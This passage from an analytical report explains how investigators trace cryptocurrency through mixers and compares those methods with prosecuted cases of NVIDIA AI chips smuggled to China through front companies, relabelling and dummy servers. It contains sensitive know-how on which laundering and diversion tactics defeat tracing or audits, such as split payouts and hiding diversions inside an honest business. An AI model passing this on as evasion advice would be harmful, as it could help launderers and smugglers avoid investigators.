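The results depend on the share of illicit money in the pool. Nadler and Schär cite estimates by blockchain analytics firms that almost 30 percent of the funds in Tornado Cash came from illicit activity. If 30 of 100 deposits were illicit, an investigator using FIFO would label 30 withdrawals as illicit and could expect nine of those labels to be correct.

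How well a mixer hides a thief also depends on how many people made the deposits. If a single thief had made 90 of the 100 deposits, a tracer could accuse whoever made any given withdrawal of being the thief and be right nine times in ten. Tornado Cash's 100-ether pool had 30,301 deposits by October 2022, but Wang and colleagues found that they came from only 6,433 addresses.

### What mixing leaves visible

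| Design | What the ledger shows | What it leaves out | Who knows the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodial mixer | Payments to and from the mixer's addresses, if the tracer can identify them | Which customer's deposit each payout settles | The operator |
| CoinJoin | All inputs and outputs, with their amounts | Which inputs paid for which of the equal outputs | In some versions, the server, the user who arranged it or all the participants |
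| Tornado Cash | Each deposit and withdrawal, with its time and address | Which deposit each withdrawal claims | Only the user who holds the secret |

Pool totals are most reliable in Tornado Cash. By the end of August 2022, its 100-ether pool had received 30,110 deposits and processed 29,222 withdrawals. The remaining 888 deposits, or 88,800 ether, were the most that users could still withdraw without new deposits. Small pools offer little anonymity. On Polygon, another blockchain, Cristodaro and colleagues counted 31 deposits and 31 withdrawals in the largest pool by August 2024. Each of those withdrawals must come from one of the 31 deposits, and later deposits can't add to the possibilities. A custodial mixer's totals are less reliable, because the tracer may miss some of its addresses and the operator can add its own money.

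Fixed totals also let a tracer work by elimination. *Tutela* (2022), a paper on a tool for measuring privacy, describes a withdrawal that could have come from any of three deposits. If an observer links one of these deposits to a different withdrawal, the chance of a correct guess rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Tornado Cash users can also create a proof that links their own deposit and withdrawal. If 90 of 100 withdrawals belonged to honest users and all of them created this proof, the remaining ten would be the illicit ones.

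The ledger also records the time of every deposit and withdrawal. A tracer can rule out any deposit made after a given withdrawal, and the time between the withdrawal and each earlier deposit may suggest which deposits are more likely sources. In a CoinJoin, the coins enter and leave in the same transaction, so there is no interval to study.

Mixer use is often visible as well. A withdrawal from Tornado Cash comes from the contract's own address, which anyone can look up. Many joint transactions can be recognized by their equal outputs, although Maxwell expected them to look like ordinary ones. Stütz and colleagues detected Wasabi and Samourai CoinJoins with more than 99 percent accuracy and found 223,597 by Samourai alone between July 2018 and February 2022. Custodial mixers can be harder to spot because they often pay customers through peeling chains, whose transactions have two outputs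 each, like ordinary payments. According to *Tumbling Down the Stairs*, roughly three-quarters of all Bitcoin transactions have one input and two outputs.

Receiving money from a mixer doesn't prove that the recipient used it. A Tornado Cash user can direct a withdrawal to anyone's address, and the recipient can't refuse it. Nadler and Schär point out that the recipient can't prove their innocence either. Someone who knows the secret behind a deposit can prove it, but a recipient who doesn't know the secret has no way to prove that.

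### Exchanges and cross-chain swaps

An ordinary exchange can break a trail unintentionally, because it pools customers' deposits and pays withdrawals from whatever coins are available. To an outsider, this looks much like a custodial mixer, and Yanovich and colleagues put the two in the same category. A large exchange also has many honest customers, whose transactions help hide those of dishonest ones.

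A cross-chain swap takes payment on one blockchain and pays out on another, for example exchanging bitcoin for ether. Neither ledger refers to the other, so a tracer has to look for a payout of about the right value at about the right time. Mariani and colleagues note that exchange rates and timing often provide enough information to match the two. They add that when the swap goes through an exchange, the exchange still has the complete record, so only outsiders lose track of the funds.

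## How investigators recover links after mixing

To link a mixer's deposits to its withdrawals, investigators look for revealing habits among users or operators, such as reusing an address or taking the whole payout in one sum. They also try to get records from people who know which deposits and withdrawals match. Links inferred from habits are hard to check, so the most informative tests use payments that researchers made themselves.

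### Clustering addresses that sign together

Investigators group addresses into clusters by assuming that addresses which sign a transaction together have one owner. If A and B sign one transaction and B and C sign another, all three go into the same cluster. Tippe and Deckers explain that this assumption relies on standard wallet software, which does not let different users pay together in one transaction.

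When CoinJoin users pay together, the rule can cause large errors because it merges whole clusters. If a thief joins a transaction with a shopkeeper who has used 200 other addresses, the thief's cluster gains 201 addresses. Joint payments may be rare in Bitcoin as a whole, as some researchers argue in defense of the rule, but a tracer who studies mixers is looking at the people most likely to make them.

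A cluster that correctly groups addresses under one key holder can also mislead investigators, because the key holder may not own the coins. An exchange signs transactions for its customers' coins, so the cluster leads to the exchange and not to the customer who deposited the stolen money.

### Identifying change

Investigators can use change to link an old address to a new one even when the two are never inputs to the same transaction. Under the simplest rule, if a transaction has two outputs and only one goes to an address that has never appeared before, investigators treat that address as the sender's change address. This assumes that the sender's wallet creates a new change address each time and that recipients reuse theirs. If Bob instead pays Alice at a new address and takes his change at an old one, the rule wrongly assigns Alice's address to Bob. If both addresses are new, the rule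 doesn't apply, and analysts turn to weaker clues such as round amounts or matching address formats.

Errors accumulate in a peeling chain because the analyst has to identify the change at every step. If the analyst is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of following ten steps correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. After one mistake, the analyst is following a customer's coins instead of the mixer's.

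*Tumbling Down the Stairs* improves the odds of recovering links by using technical settings as a fingerprint of the mixer Anonymixer. The operator had written custom wallet software that varied these settings so that successive payments would seem to come from different people. One setting gives the earliest block that may include a transaction, and another turns that limit on or off. The software apparently set the two independently, so some transactions had a limit that was turned off. Among version 2 Bitcoin transactions, only 49 of about 2.17 million in roughly a week had this combination.

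The researchers ran 22 test sessions and followed the chains outwards from their own payments. They identified 344 addresses as the mixer's and 461 as customers'. They could verify the results only for their own payments, because they had no independent data on the rest. The chains carried just 0.85 bitcoins in total. The method stops whenever the mixer pays out an entire input, because that leaves no change to follow.

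### Matching amounts and times

If a customer deposits an amount d and the mixer's fee is between f₁ and f₂, a single payout should be between d(1 − f₂) and d(1 − f₁). The tracer lists every payment in that range made within the mixer's longest delay after the deposit. This works when customers withdraw the whole sum in one payment soon after depositing it. It produces false links when strangers happen to receive similar amounts in the same period.

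Tippe and Deckers tried matching deposits to payouts by amount and time, using test payments through two current mixers. They sent about 0.004 bitcoins to the first and searched all Bitcoin payments in the next 24 hours for possible payouts. When they used the exact fee, they found two candidates, one of which was their own payout. When they allowed for the mixer's full range of fees, they found 4,453. If the mixer had split the payout in two, either part could have been any smaller amount, and there would have been 461,140 candidates.

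The second mixer split its payout, and no single payment that day matched the combined sum. Even a search for the exact amounts received, which an investigator would not normally know, returned 150 payments for one part and three for the other. The two test payments show how much harder a split payout is to trace, though they can't establish a success rate for mixers in general. Of the 20 services that Tippe and Deckers surveyed, 17 allowed at least two payout addresses.

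### Address taint analysis

Address taint analysis marks whole addresses instead of particular coins. Once an address receives tainted coins, the method marks everything the address ever holds and every address it pays, even if the payment came before the tainted coins. The method works because mixer operators tend to run deposits and payouts through the same central addresses at one time or another. It also marks outsiders who dealt with any of those addresses.

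Tironsakkul and colleagues tested the method on the same 15 payments that ordinary taint analysis had failed to trace. The basic version reached the withdrawals in 12 cases. A version that also used clustering traced the one payment sent through Blockchain.info, a wallet company with a mixing feature. The other two had gone through Bitcoin Fog, which left deposits untouched for about six months and paid customers with other coins. For these, the team started from another known Bitcoin Fog payout, traced it back three days to the addresses that had funded it, and then traced forwards from those addresses.

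The 12 successes are weak evidence that the basic method beats guessing, because in those cases it marked about 80 percent of all Bitcoin outputs in the period. Marking four-fifths of the outputs at random would catch a given withdrawal four times in five, or 12 times in 15. Cases with several withdrawals would be harder to solve by chance, because the team required the method to find all of them.

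The team then kept only payments that matched the mixer's usual pattern. Each payment had to be smaller than the deposit minus the mixer's fee. Where the service was consistent enough, the payment also had to have the usual number of inputs and outputs and the usual network fee. The table shows one payment for each of five services, with the simplest version of address taint that worked.

| Service | All outputs in the period | Address taint alone | Filters alone | Both |
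|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain.info | 485,155 | 451,840 | 87 | 84 |
| Bitcoin Fog | 713,899 | 682,901 | 9,804 | 9,428 |
| BitLaundry | 1,013,374 | 841,563 | 24,885 | 23,617 |
| Bitlaunder | 2,156,487 | 1,712,671 | 428,042 | 371,251 |
| Helix Light | 1,777,542 | 1,326,101 | 6,160 | 5,731 |

The filters accounted for nearly all the reduction in candidates. They were easier to set than they would be in an investigation, because the team calibrated them on the withdrawals it was trying to find. Even so, only the Blockchain.info payment ended with fewer than 5,000 candidates. Tironsakkul and colleagues warn that careless use of the method could incriminate innocent people.

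### Linking Tornado Cash deposits to withdrawals

Tornado Cash uses fixed deposit sizes, so researchers match deposits to withdrawals by address and timing instead of amount. Cristodaro and colleagues applied three rules to withdrawals on Ethereum, Polygon and BNB Smart Chain up to August 2024. The first links a deposit and a withdrawal that use the same address. The second links a deposit and a withdrawal whose addresses have paid each other directly. Together these two rules linked 5.1 to 12.6 percent of withdrawals, depending on the blockchain. The third rule pairs each remaining deposit with the earliest withdrawal in the blocks that follow, and it added 15 to 22 percentage points.

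Address reuse is the most reliable of these clues. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026), a study of the Ethereum mixer Railgun, calls it the only one of its rules that cannot produce a false link. In Tornado Cash, however, it can produce one if someone withdraws to another person's address. Direct payments often reveal a user who tops up the withdrawal address from the deposit address, but they can also link two people who only do business with each other.

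The timing rule is much weaker. In a busy pool, someone will usually make a withdrawal soon after a deposit, so the rule would pair deposits with withdrawals even if users withdrew in random order. Cristodaro and colleagues report that their timing matches are unlikely to be due to chance, but the statistical test they describe compares direct payments between addresses. They had no known pairs to check any of the three rules against.

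*How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, based on 27 thefts from 2020 to 2025 in which public investigations had identified both deposits and withdrawals, mostly in Tornado Cash and sometimes in Railgun. The thieves had deposited about $1.1 billion. Checking for address reuse exposed only 1.48 percent of their addresses, in three of the cases. Checking for direct payments exposed 1.27 percent, in four cases, and checking for deposit addresses that started a withdrawal transaction exposed 0.64 percent, in two.

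These are shares of addresses, not withdrawals, so they are not strictly comparable with the 5.1 to 12.6 percent that Cristodaro and colleagues found among all users. But they suggest that the rules mostly expose careless people with little to hide. The labels in this test are also inferences, made by investigators who had more evidence than the rules use. Fu and colleagues could include a theft only if someone had already traced at least one withdrawal, so the thieves who hid best are missing. Even in the thefts they included, investigators had identified 5,349 deposits but only 3,951 withdrawals.

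Machine learning models still lack confirmed links to learn from. *HiLoMix* (Tu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.84 for a model trained to link Tornado Cash addresses, where 1 would mean that the model found every link and made no false ones. But the 4,074 links treated as correct came from rules of the same kind as address reuse, so the score mainly measures how well the model reproduces those rules. In another test, the model ranked each supposed link against 50 alternatives and placed it in the top three 52 percent of the time, but a real Tornado Cash pool can have thousands of candidates.

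Fu and colleagues had more success with an easier question than which deposit matches which withdrawal. Their program, MixGuard, looks for transactions that resemble laundering and groups those that seem to come from the same theft. Outside the mixer, the thieves behaved differently from other users. Their money took a median of 10.5 days to get from its source to the mixer, compared with 2.8 hours for other users' money, and 6.7 days to get from the mixer to an exchange or other service, compared with 2 hours. They also swapped their coins for other tokens far more often after withdrawal.

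MixGuard was tested on thefts left out of its training data, and 95.76 percent of the transactions it flagged were labeled as laundering. About 31 percent of the transactions in the dataset were laundering. In a pool with a smaller share, more of the flags would be wrong even if the program flagged honest users at the same rate. The team also ran MixGuard on Ethereum data from January 2026 and validated the four incidents it found, which involved more than $15 million. Knowing which theft a withdrawal belongs to may be as useful to an investigator as knowing its exact deposit.

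### Servers, letters and exchange accounts

Investigators can use other records to answer, within minutes, questions that the ledger leaves open. Tippe and Deckers reviewed the US cases against the operators of the mixers ChipMixer, Helix and Bitcoin Fog. In each case, investigators had sent test payments through the mixer, but these did not lead directly to the operator. In the ChipMixer case, the FBI found a server's IP address, which the anonymity network Tor was supposed to hide. The address led them to the server, then to account details and finally to the operator. In the Bitcoin Fog case, investigators traced the bitcoins used to pay for the website's hosting.

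Operators often promise to destroy their logs, and Bitcoin Fog said it deleted them after a week. But mixers also give customers records that the operators cannot delete. Of the 20 services in Tippe and Deckers's survey, 15 gave customers a signed letter of guarantee, which a cheated customer can publish as proof. Anonymixer's letter lists the deposit addresses along with the payout addresses, amounts and delays. Police who find the letter on a suspect's computer can use it to link the deposits to the payouts.

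Other companies may hold part of the record too. Thirteen of the 20 services used Cloudflare, which relays web traffic, and *Tumbling Down the Stairs* points out that such a relay decrypts what customers send to the mixer. The second mixer that Tippe and Deckers tested paid its customers from addresses that commercial tracing services attributed to the exchange HTX. If the attribution is right, HTX should be able to identify whose accounts made the payments. An exchange that checks identities can also name a customer who received coins withdrawn from a mixer. That customer may be the thief or someone who bought the coins from the thief, so investigators would still need to question them.

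### The Bitcoin Fog dispute

In 2024 a US court convicted Roman Sterlingov of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The prosecution relied partly on Reactor, tracing software that Chainalysis sells to police forces and exchanges. Reactor groups addresses by shared signatures, patterns of behaviour and information from outside the ledger. The defence wanted the court to exclude Reactor's results as unreliable.

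US courts assess expert methods under the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 case. *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), a law firm's account of the ruling, lists four factors: whether the method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether specialists accept it. The factors are flexible, so a method can fail one and still be admissible.

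The defence had a strong point about the error rate of Chainalysis's Reactor software. Elizabeth Bisbee, who led investigations at the company's government business, testified in 2023 that she knew of no scientific evidence for Reactor's accuracy. Chainalysis had not kept a central record of addresses that the software wrongly included or left out. It said it had designed Reactor to miss an address sooner than add a wrong one. The government argued that investigators used the software constantly and could check its results against subpoenaed records.

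The judge admitted the evidence in February 2024. Routine use is some evidence of reliability, because a tool that regularly sent agents to the wrong exchange would soon lose its customers. But it is a poor substitute for an error rate, because agents follow up the leads that look promising and nobody has to record the ones that fail. A conservative design also doesn't establish that a tool makes few errors unless someone measures the results.

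Tippe and Deckers's tests, which used two other commercial services, AMLBot and Crystal Blockchain, show why measurement matters. One service blacklisted the address where the second mixer had received the researchers' own, legally bought coins, while the other gave it a risk score of 26 percent. The scores for a nearby address were 73 and 30 percent. Either at least one service was badly wrong, or the two defined risk differently.

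In the Bitcoin Fog case, clustering errors would have affected the dollar totals most. According to L33tz and Baydakova, who reported on the appeal hearing for the news site The Rage, the government said the mixer had processed close to $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million related to darknet markets. Both figures depend on which addresses the analysts assigned to the mixer and to the markets. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* nevertheless refers in its subheading to hundreds of millions in illicit proceeds. The link to Sterlingov depended more on the hosting payments, which investigators could follow without unmixing anything.

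On appeal, the defence called the forensic evidence circumstantial (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer sufficiently reliable (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). The ruling settles whether a jury could hear that evidence, but investigators can't learn from it how often Reactor is wrong, because nobody in the case had to produce an error rate.

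### What tracing achieved after the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. Tracing firms, exchanges and amateur investigators joined the search, and Bybit offered rewards for help freezing the money.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, wrote on 4 March that 77 percent of the stolen money was still traceable, 20 percent had "gone dark" and 3 percent was frozen. By his 21 April count, 68.57 percent of the roughly $1.4 billion was traceable (about $960 million), 27.59 percent had gone dark ($386 million) and 3.84 percent was frozen ($54 million). The thieves had converted most of the ether to bitcoin and sent some of that through mixers, chiefly Wasabi.

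These are the victim's own figures, and "traceable" means only that someone could point to the addresses, not that anyone knew who held the keys or could take the money back. For every dollar frozen by April, tracers could see about 18 more that they could not freeze. Mixing accounted for only part of the loss, since most of the money remained traceable but under the thieves' control.

### When an intermediary fails to hide goods

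Any intermediary that pools goods, including a chip reseller, should have the same weaknesses, although this is an inference from the mixer evidence. A small pool hides little. If a reseller had only two customers for a server model in a month, an investigator who found one of the servers would have two firms to visit, much as Tippe and Deckers had two candidates for their first payout.

Investigators can also match distinctive amounts. The Chinese buyer who wanted 2,400 H100 chips needed 300 eight-chip servers. If a reseller received 300 servers of one model and shipped 300 a few weeks later, the match would be suspicious even without serial numbers. Splitting the order into fifteen shipments of 20 would make the match harder to spot, just as several payout addresses do for a mixer's customer. Investigators also couldn't search for matches as Tippe and Deckers did, because there is no shared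 ledger of server shipments.

Kept records help investigators most, because one invoice can show a link that would otherwise take thousands of guesses to find. A mixer can run without customer names, and none of the 20 services in the survey asked for them. A reseller needs to know where to deliver, and usually has to keep accounts for tax and warranty claims. It can falsify those records, but its supplier, carrier and bank have their own records of parts of each sale. Whether a reseller hides chips as well as a mixer hides coins therefore depends heavily on whether investigators can get these records and whether the names in them are real.

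## How diverted chips moved in the prosecuted cases

Since November 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described how smugglers allegedly got NVIDIA chips to buyers in China. A company that looked like a permitted customer generally placed the order, and false papers concealed the real buyer. Unlike a mixer, a front company hides who the buyer is without hiding the goods among other people's.

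The table covers five US cases. Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global and the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun have pleaded guilty. The claims about the other defendants come from charges that prosecutors still had to prove. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants across five cases. It also mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't link them to particular cases.

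| Case | Buyer on the order | Chips or servers | What was false | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips exported; ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips stopped | Contracts and destination | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | Hao Global and unnamed straw purchasers | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or attempted | Brand labels, description of the goods, recipients | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; two others charged |
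| Supermicro servers, New York | A company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | End user, boxes, serial-number stickers | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; one defendant pleaded not guilty; one at large |
| Orders through Thailand, Georgia | Two Thai companies | 1,250 servers ordered; neither sale completed | End user | Three people charged, March 2026 |
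| Earthmade Computer, California | Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | End user and destination | Owner arrested, October 2026 |

### Front companies in Florida and Texas

According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy chips and export them to China without a licence. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Two shipments totalling 400 A100 chips, an older NVIDIA model, got through by way of Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which contained 50 H200 chips and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips. The conspirators allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China by wire transfer.

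Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama provided chips to Ho, is one of the four people charged. An honest supplier might have asked why a property company wanted data-centre chips, but prosecutors say Raymond was part of the scheme.

In the Texas case, Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* states that from October 2024 to May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers, misstating the goods and the recipients. Wire transfers of more than $50 million from China helped pay for the scheme.

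*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney whose office brought the case, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Hsu's sentencing was due on 18 February 2026.

The relabelling allegation comes from a related complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. Straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else, allegedly claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. The chips then allegedly went to several US warehouses, where Gong's workers replaced the NVIDIA labels with ones bearing the name of SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist. The export papers allegedly described the chips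 as generic computer parts. Hsu's plea does not establish any of this, because the allegation is against Gong.

Another defendant, Benlin Yuan, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors say he helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to say that the goods were going to China. He also allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get back equipment that federal authorities had detained. The department does not explain what made the authorities suspicious.

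Smugglers used straw purchasers to hide the real customer from sellers. They also used false labels to hide the chips from customs officers and warehouse workers, who see only a crate and its papers. A Bitcoin thief doesn't need to disguise the stolen coins in this way, because they have no physical appearance.

### A reseller in California

Federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one transaction from the indictment, in which Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million,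 to be shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Another member of the alleged conspiracy later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer based in China.

A US customs officer would have had little reason to stop such a shipment. EconoTimes reports that the labels gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and prosecutors say neither required a licence at the time. The November 2026 rule has since changed that for many buyers.

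The payments looked stranger than the shipping papers. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally charge to move goods and do not buy the cargo, so an investigator with the bank records would have had an obvious reason to ask why these two were paying Earthmade.

### Orders that failed the sellers' checks

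Sellers blocked the attempted purchases in the Thailand case. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, tried to buy servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai companies.

In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China, and he signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there. In January 2024, he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

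That month, English and the seller emailed about an upcoming compliance review, and English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. In February, the chip's manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that sale also failed.

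NVIDIA told CRN that its "due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). It did work in this case, but the would-be buyers had introduced a Chinese partner to the seller by email. They were also careless in their text messages to each other, which prosecutors have. Zheng told Kelly not to mention China because it would draw the government's attention, and then assured him that nobody could use their talk as evidence. A more careful buyer would have given the seller much less to notice. NVIDIA also can't judge its checks from the failed orders alone, because it doesn't know how many smugglers passed them.

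### The Supermicro case

The largest US case concerns servers made by Supermicro. The company is not a defendant, and it says that the alleged conduct broke its own rules. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office, and Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route:

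1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro.
2. The defendants and the executives prepared false documents that presented Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the sales.
3. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and from there to Company-1.
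4. Company-1 used a shipping and logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

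In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team audited Company-1's stock and counted 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at dummies, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines, and that the real servers had already gone to China. They put the total number of dummies in the thousands.

Even if all 2,107 servers had been genuine, the auditors were probably looking at only part of the stock that Company-1 should have had. If Company-1 had spent its $2.5 billion on that many servers, each would have cost about $1.2 million, roughly four times the price in the Earthmade transaction. Some purchases may have come after the audit, and newer models cost more, which could explain part of the difference.

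The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for it by unpacking some of the same dummies at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. They used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them on 18 December. Prosecutors also say Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

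The defendants discussed the scheme on encrypted messaging apps, but prosecutors obtained messages. In August 2025, a broker sent Liaw a link to a press release about other arrests for chip smuggling, according to Fortune (2026). Liaw replied with a string of sobbing emojis and, prosecutors say, continued the scheme. Other messages covered how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China to send them.

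Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A later version of the same Reuters story, published by AsiaOne under the same title (2026), lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

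Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Sun has admitted his guilt, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang.

### The Taiwanese indictment

Prosecutors in Taiwan have also charged employees of companies in the supply chain. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted senior managers from Taiwanese firms and from the Taiwan branches of international companies, accusing them of illegally selling Supermicro servers with advanced NVIDIA chips to buyers in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

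A case in Taiwan concerns 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, according to Stan (2026), *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Evertiq's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the nine accused include one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. Focus Taiwan's headline gives the number of accused as eight.

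None of this is proven, but if insiders did help in the Taiwanese and Supermicro cases, a seller's checks are less reliable than the failed Thai orders suggest. Employees who know what the checks cover can help a buyer pass them, and a senior executive may be able to overrule the people who run them.

### Why a front company is not a mixer

A mixer needs honest customers, whose money hides the illicit funds. Janford and Hao Global could hide the Chinese buyer's name from a supplier, but prosecutors describe no legitimate sales at either company that could have hidden the diverted chips.

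A front company loses most of its usefulness to smugglers once investigators identify it, because they can then treat everything it bought as suspect, whereas Tornado Cash still works although everyone knows it is a mixer. The poison rule wrongly flags many honest withdrawals from a mixer, but it would wrongly flag few purchases by a company that bought only for smugglers.

Company-1 is a less certain case. The $510 million that prosecutors trace to China in 2025 is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion it spent, so based on these figures alone, it could have had a large honest business. The dummies and false leases suggest it did not, because a company with thousands of real servers in real data centres could have shown those to the inspectors.

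An honest business would have been useful to Company-1 for that reason. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 servers, runs 900 of them itself and diverts 100. An inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those machines. There is about a 35 percent chance that the firm still has all ten and can show them without deception. If it has diverted all 1,000, it can't show any genuine server from the list. A reseller or cloud company that diverts a small share of its stock would therefore be much closer to a mixer than the companies in most of these cases.

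Earthmade may also have sold servers to ordinary customers. Kovar notes that its website offers a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and that it appears to resell several NVIDIA products. If it had many ordinary customers, an investigator could not assume that any particular server it bought had gone to China. But the honest sales would have to be large enough to hide the illicit ones, and a few million dollars in ordinary sales would not hide $176 million in payments from two shipping companies.

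Freight firms are more likely to carry legitimate cargo that can hide diverted servers. The firm that repacked Company-1's servers and the logistics company in Hong Kong may both have handled goods for many other customers. An unmarked box attracts less attention in a warehouse full of other people's boxes. However, an investigator could use a freight firm's delivery records to find out where the servers went. The official accounts do not give the amount of legitimate cargo either firm carried.

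Company-1 could also have mixed the orders of several Chinese customers by sending them all identical servers in unmarked boxes. An investigator might then have been unable to tell which customer received a particular server. This would matter less to a prosecutor than to someone studying who in China has the chips, because delivering the server to any of those customers without a licence was already an offence.

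The ledger around a mixer is incomplete but accurate, whereas the sales papers in these cases named a false final user, so a tracer who believed them would not know that part of the trail was missing. But someone could check the papers by visiting a warehouse, so the defendants allegedly had to keep producing leases, dummies and stickers to support them whenever auditors or officials took an interest. A mixer's customer has no such work to do after the withdrawal.

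Smugglers have one advantage over Bitcoin thieves, who usually have to cash out through an exchange. The buyer of a diverted server wants to run it and never has to sell it. NVIDIA told Gerut (2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*) that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. That makes a smuggled server less attractive, but the buyers in these cases evidently thought the chips were worth the money.

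### The cases that investigators miss

Court records are a biased sample of smuggling, because investigators are more likely to find some methods than others. Suppose smugglers send half their chips through simple front companies and half through resellers with large honest businesses. If investigators detect 10 percent of the first half and 1 percent of the second, about 91 percent of the detected chips will have gone through front companies. These rates are invented, but any such difference would make mixing look rarer in court than it is in practice.

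The known cases probably cover only a small part of the trade. Dennis adds up four of the US cases to get roughly $974 million, although the sum combines the value of goods with wire payments. At $50,000 per chip, the price the Chinese buyer in Malaysia was to pay, this would be about 19,500 chips over several years. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

Some of the defendants also made avoidable mistakes. A company named like a property business bought supercomputers, a buyer copied his Chinese partner into a compliance discussion, and two brokers allegedly prepared fake servers in front of surveillance cameras. More careful smugglers may be operating undetected.

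The Supermicro case is a partial exception. A lawyer named Rybicki told Fortune (2026) that it was "a pretty sophisticated scheme" and that compliance staff had apparently not detected it. The holds and audits show that they were at least concerned about Company-1, even if they did not recognise the dummies. So investigators sometimes uncover elaborate schemes, particularly when the quantities are large.

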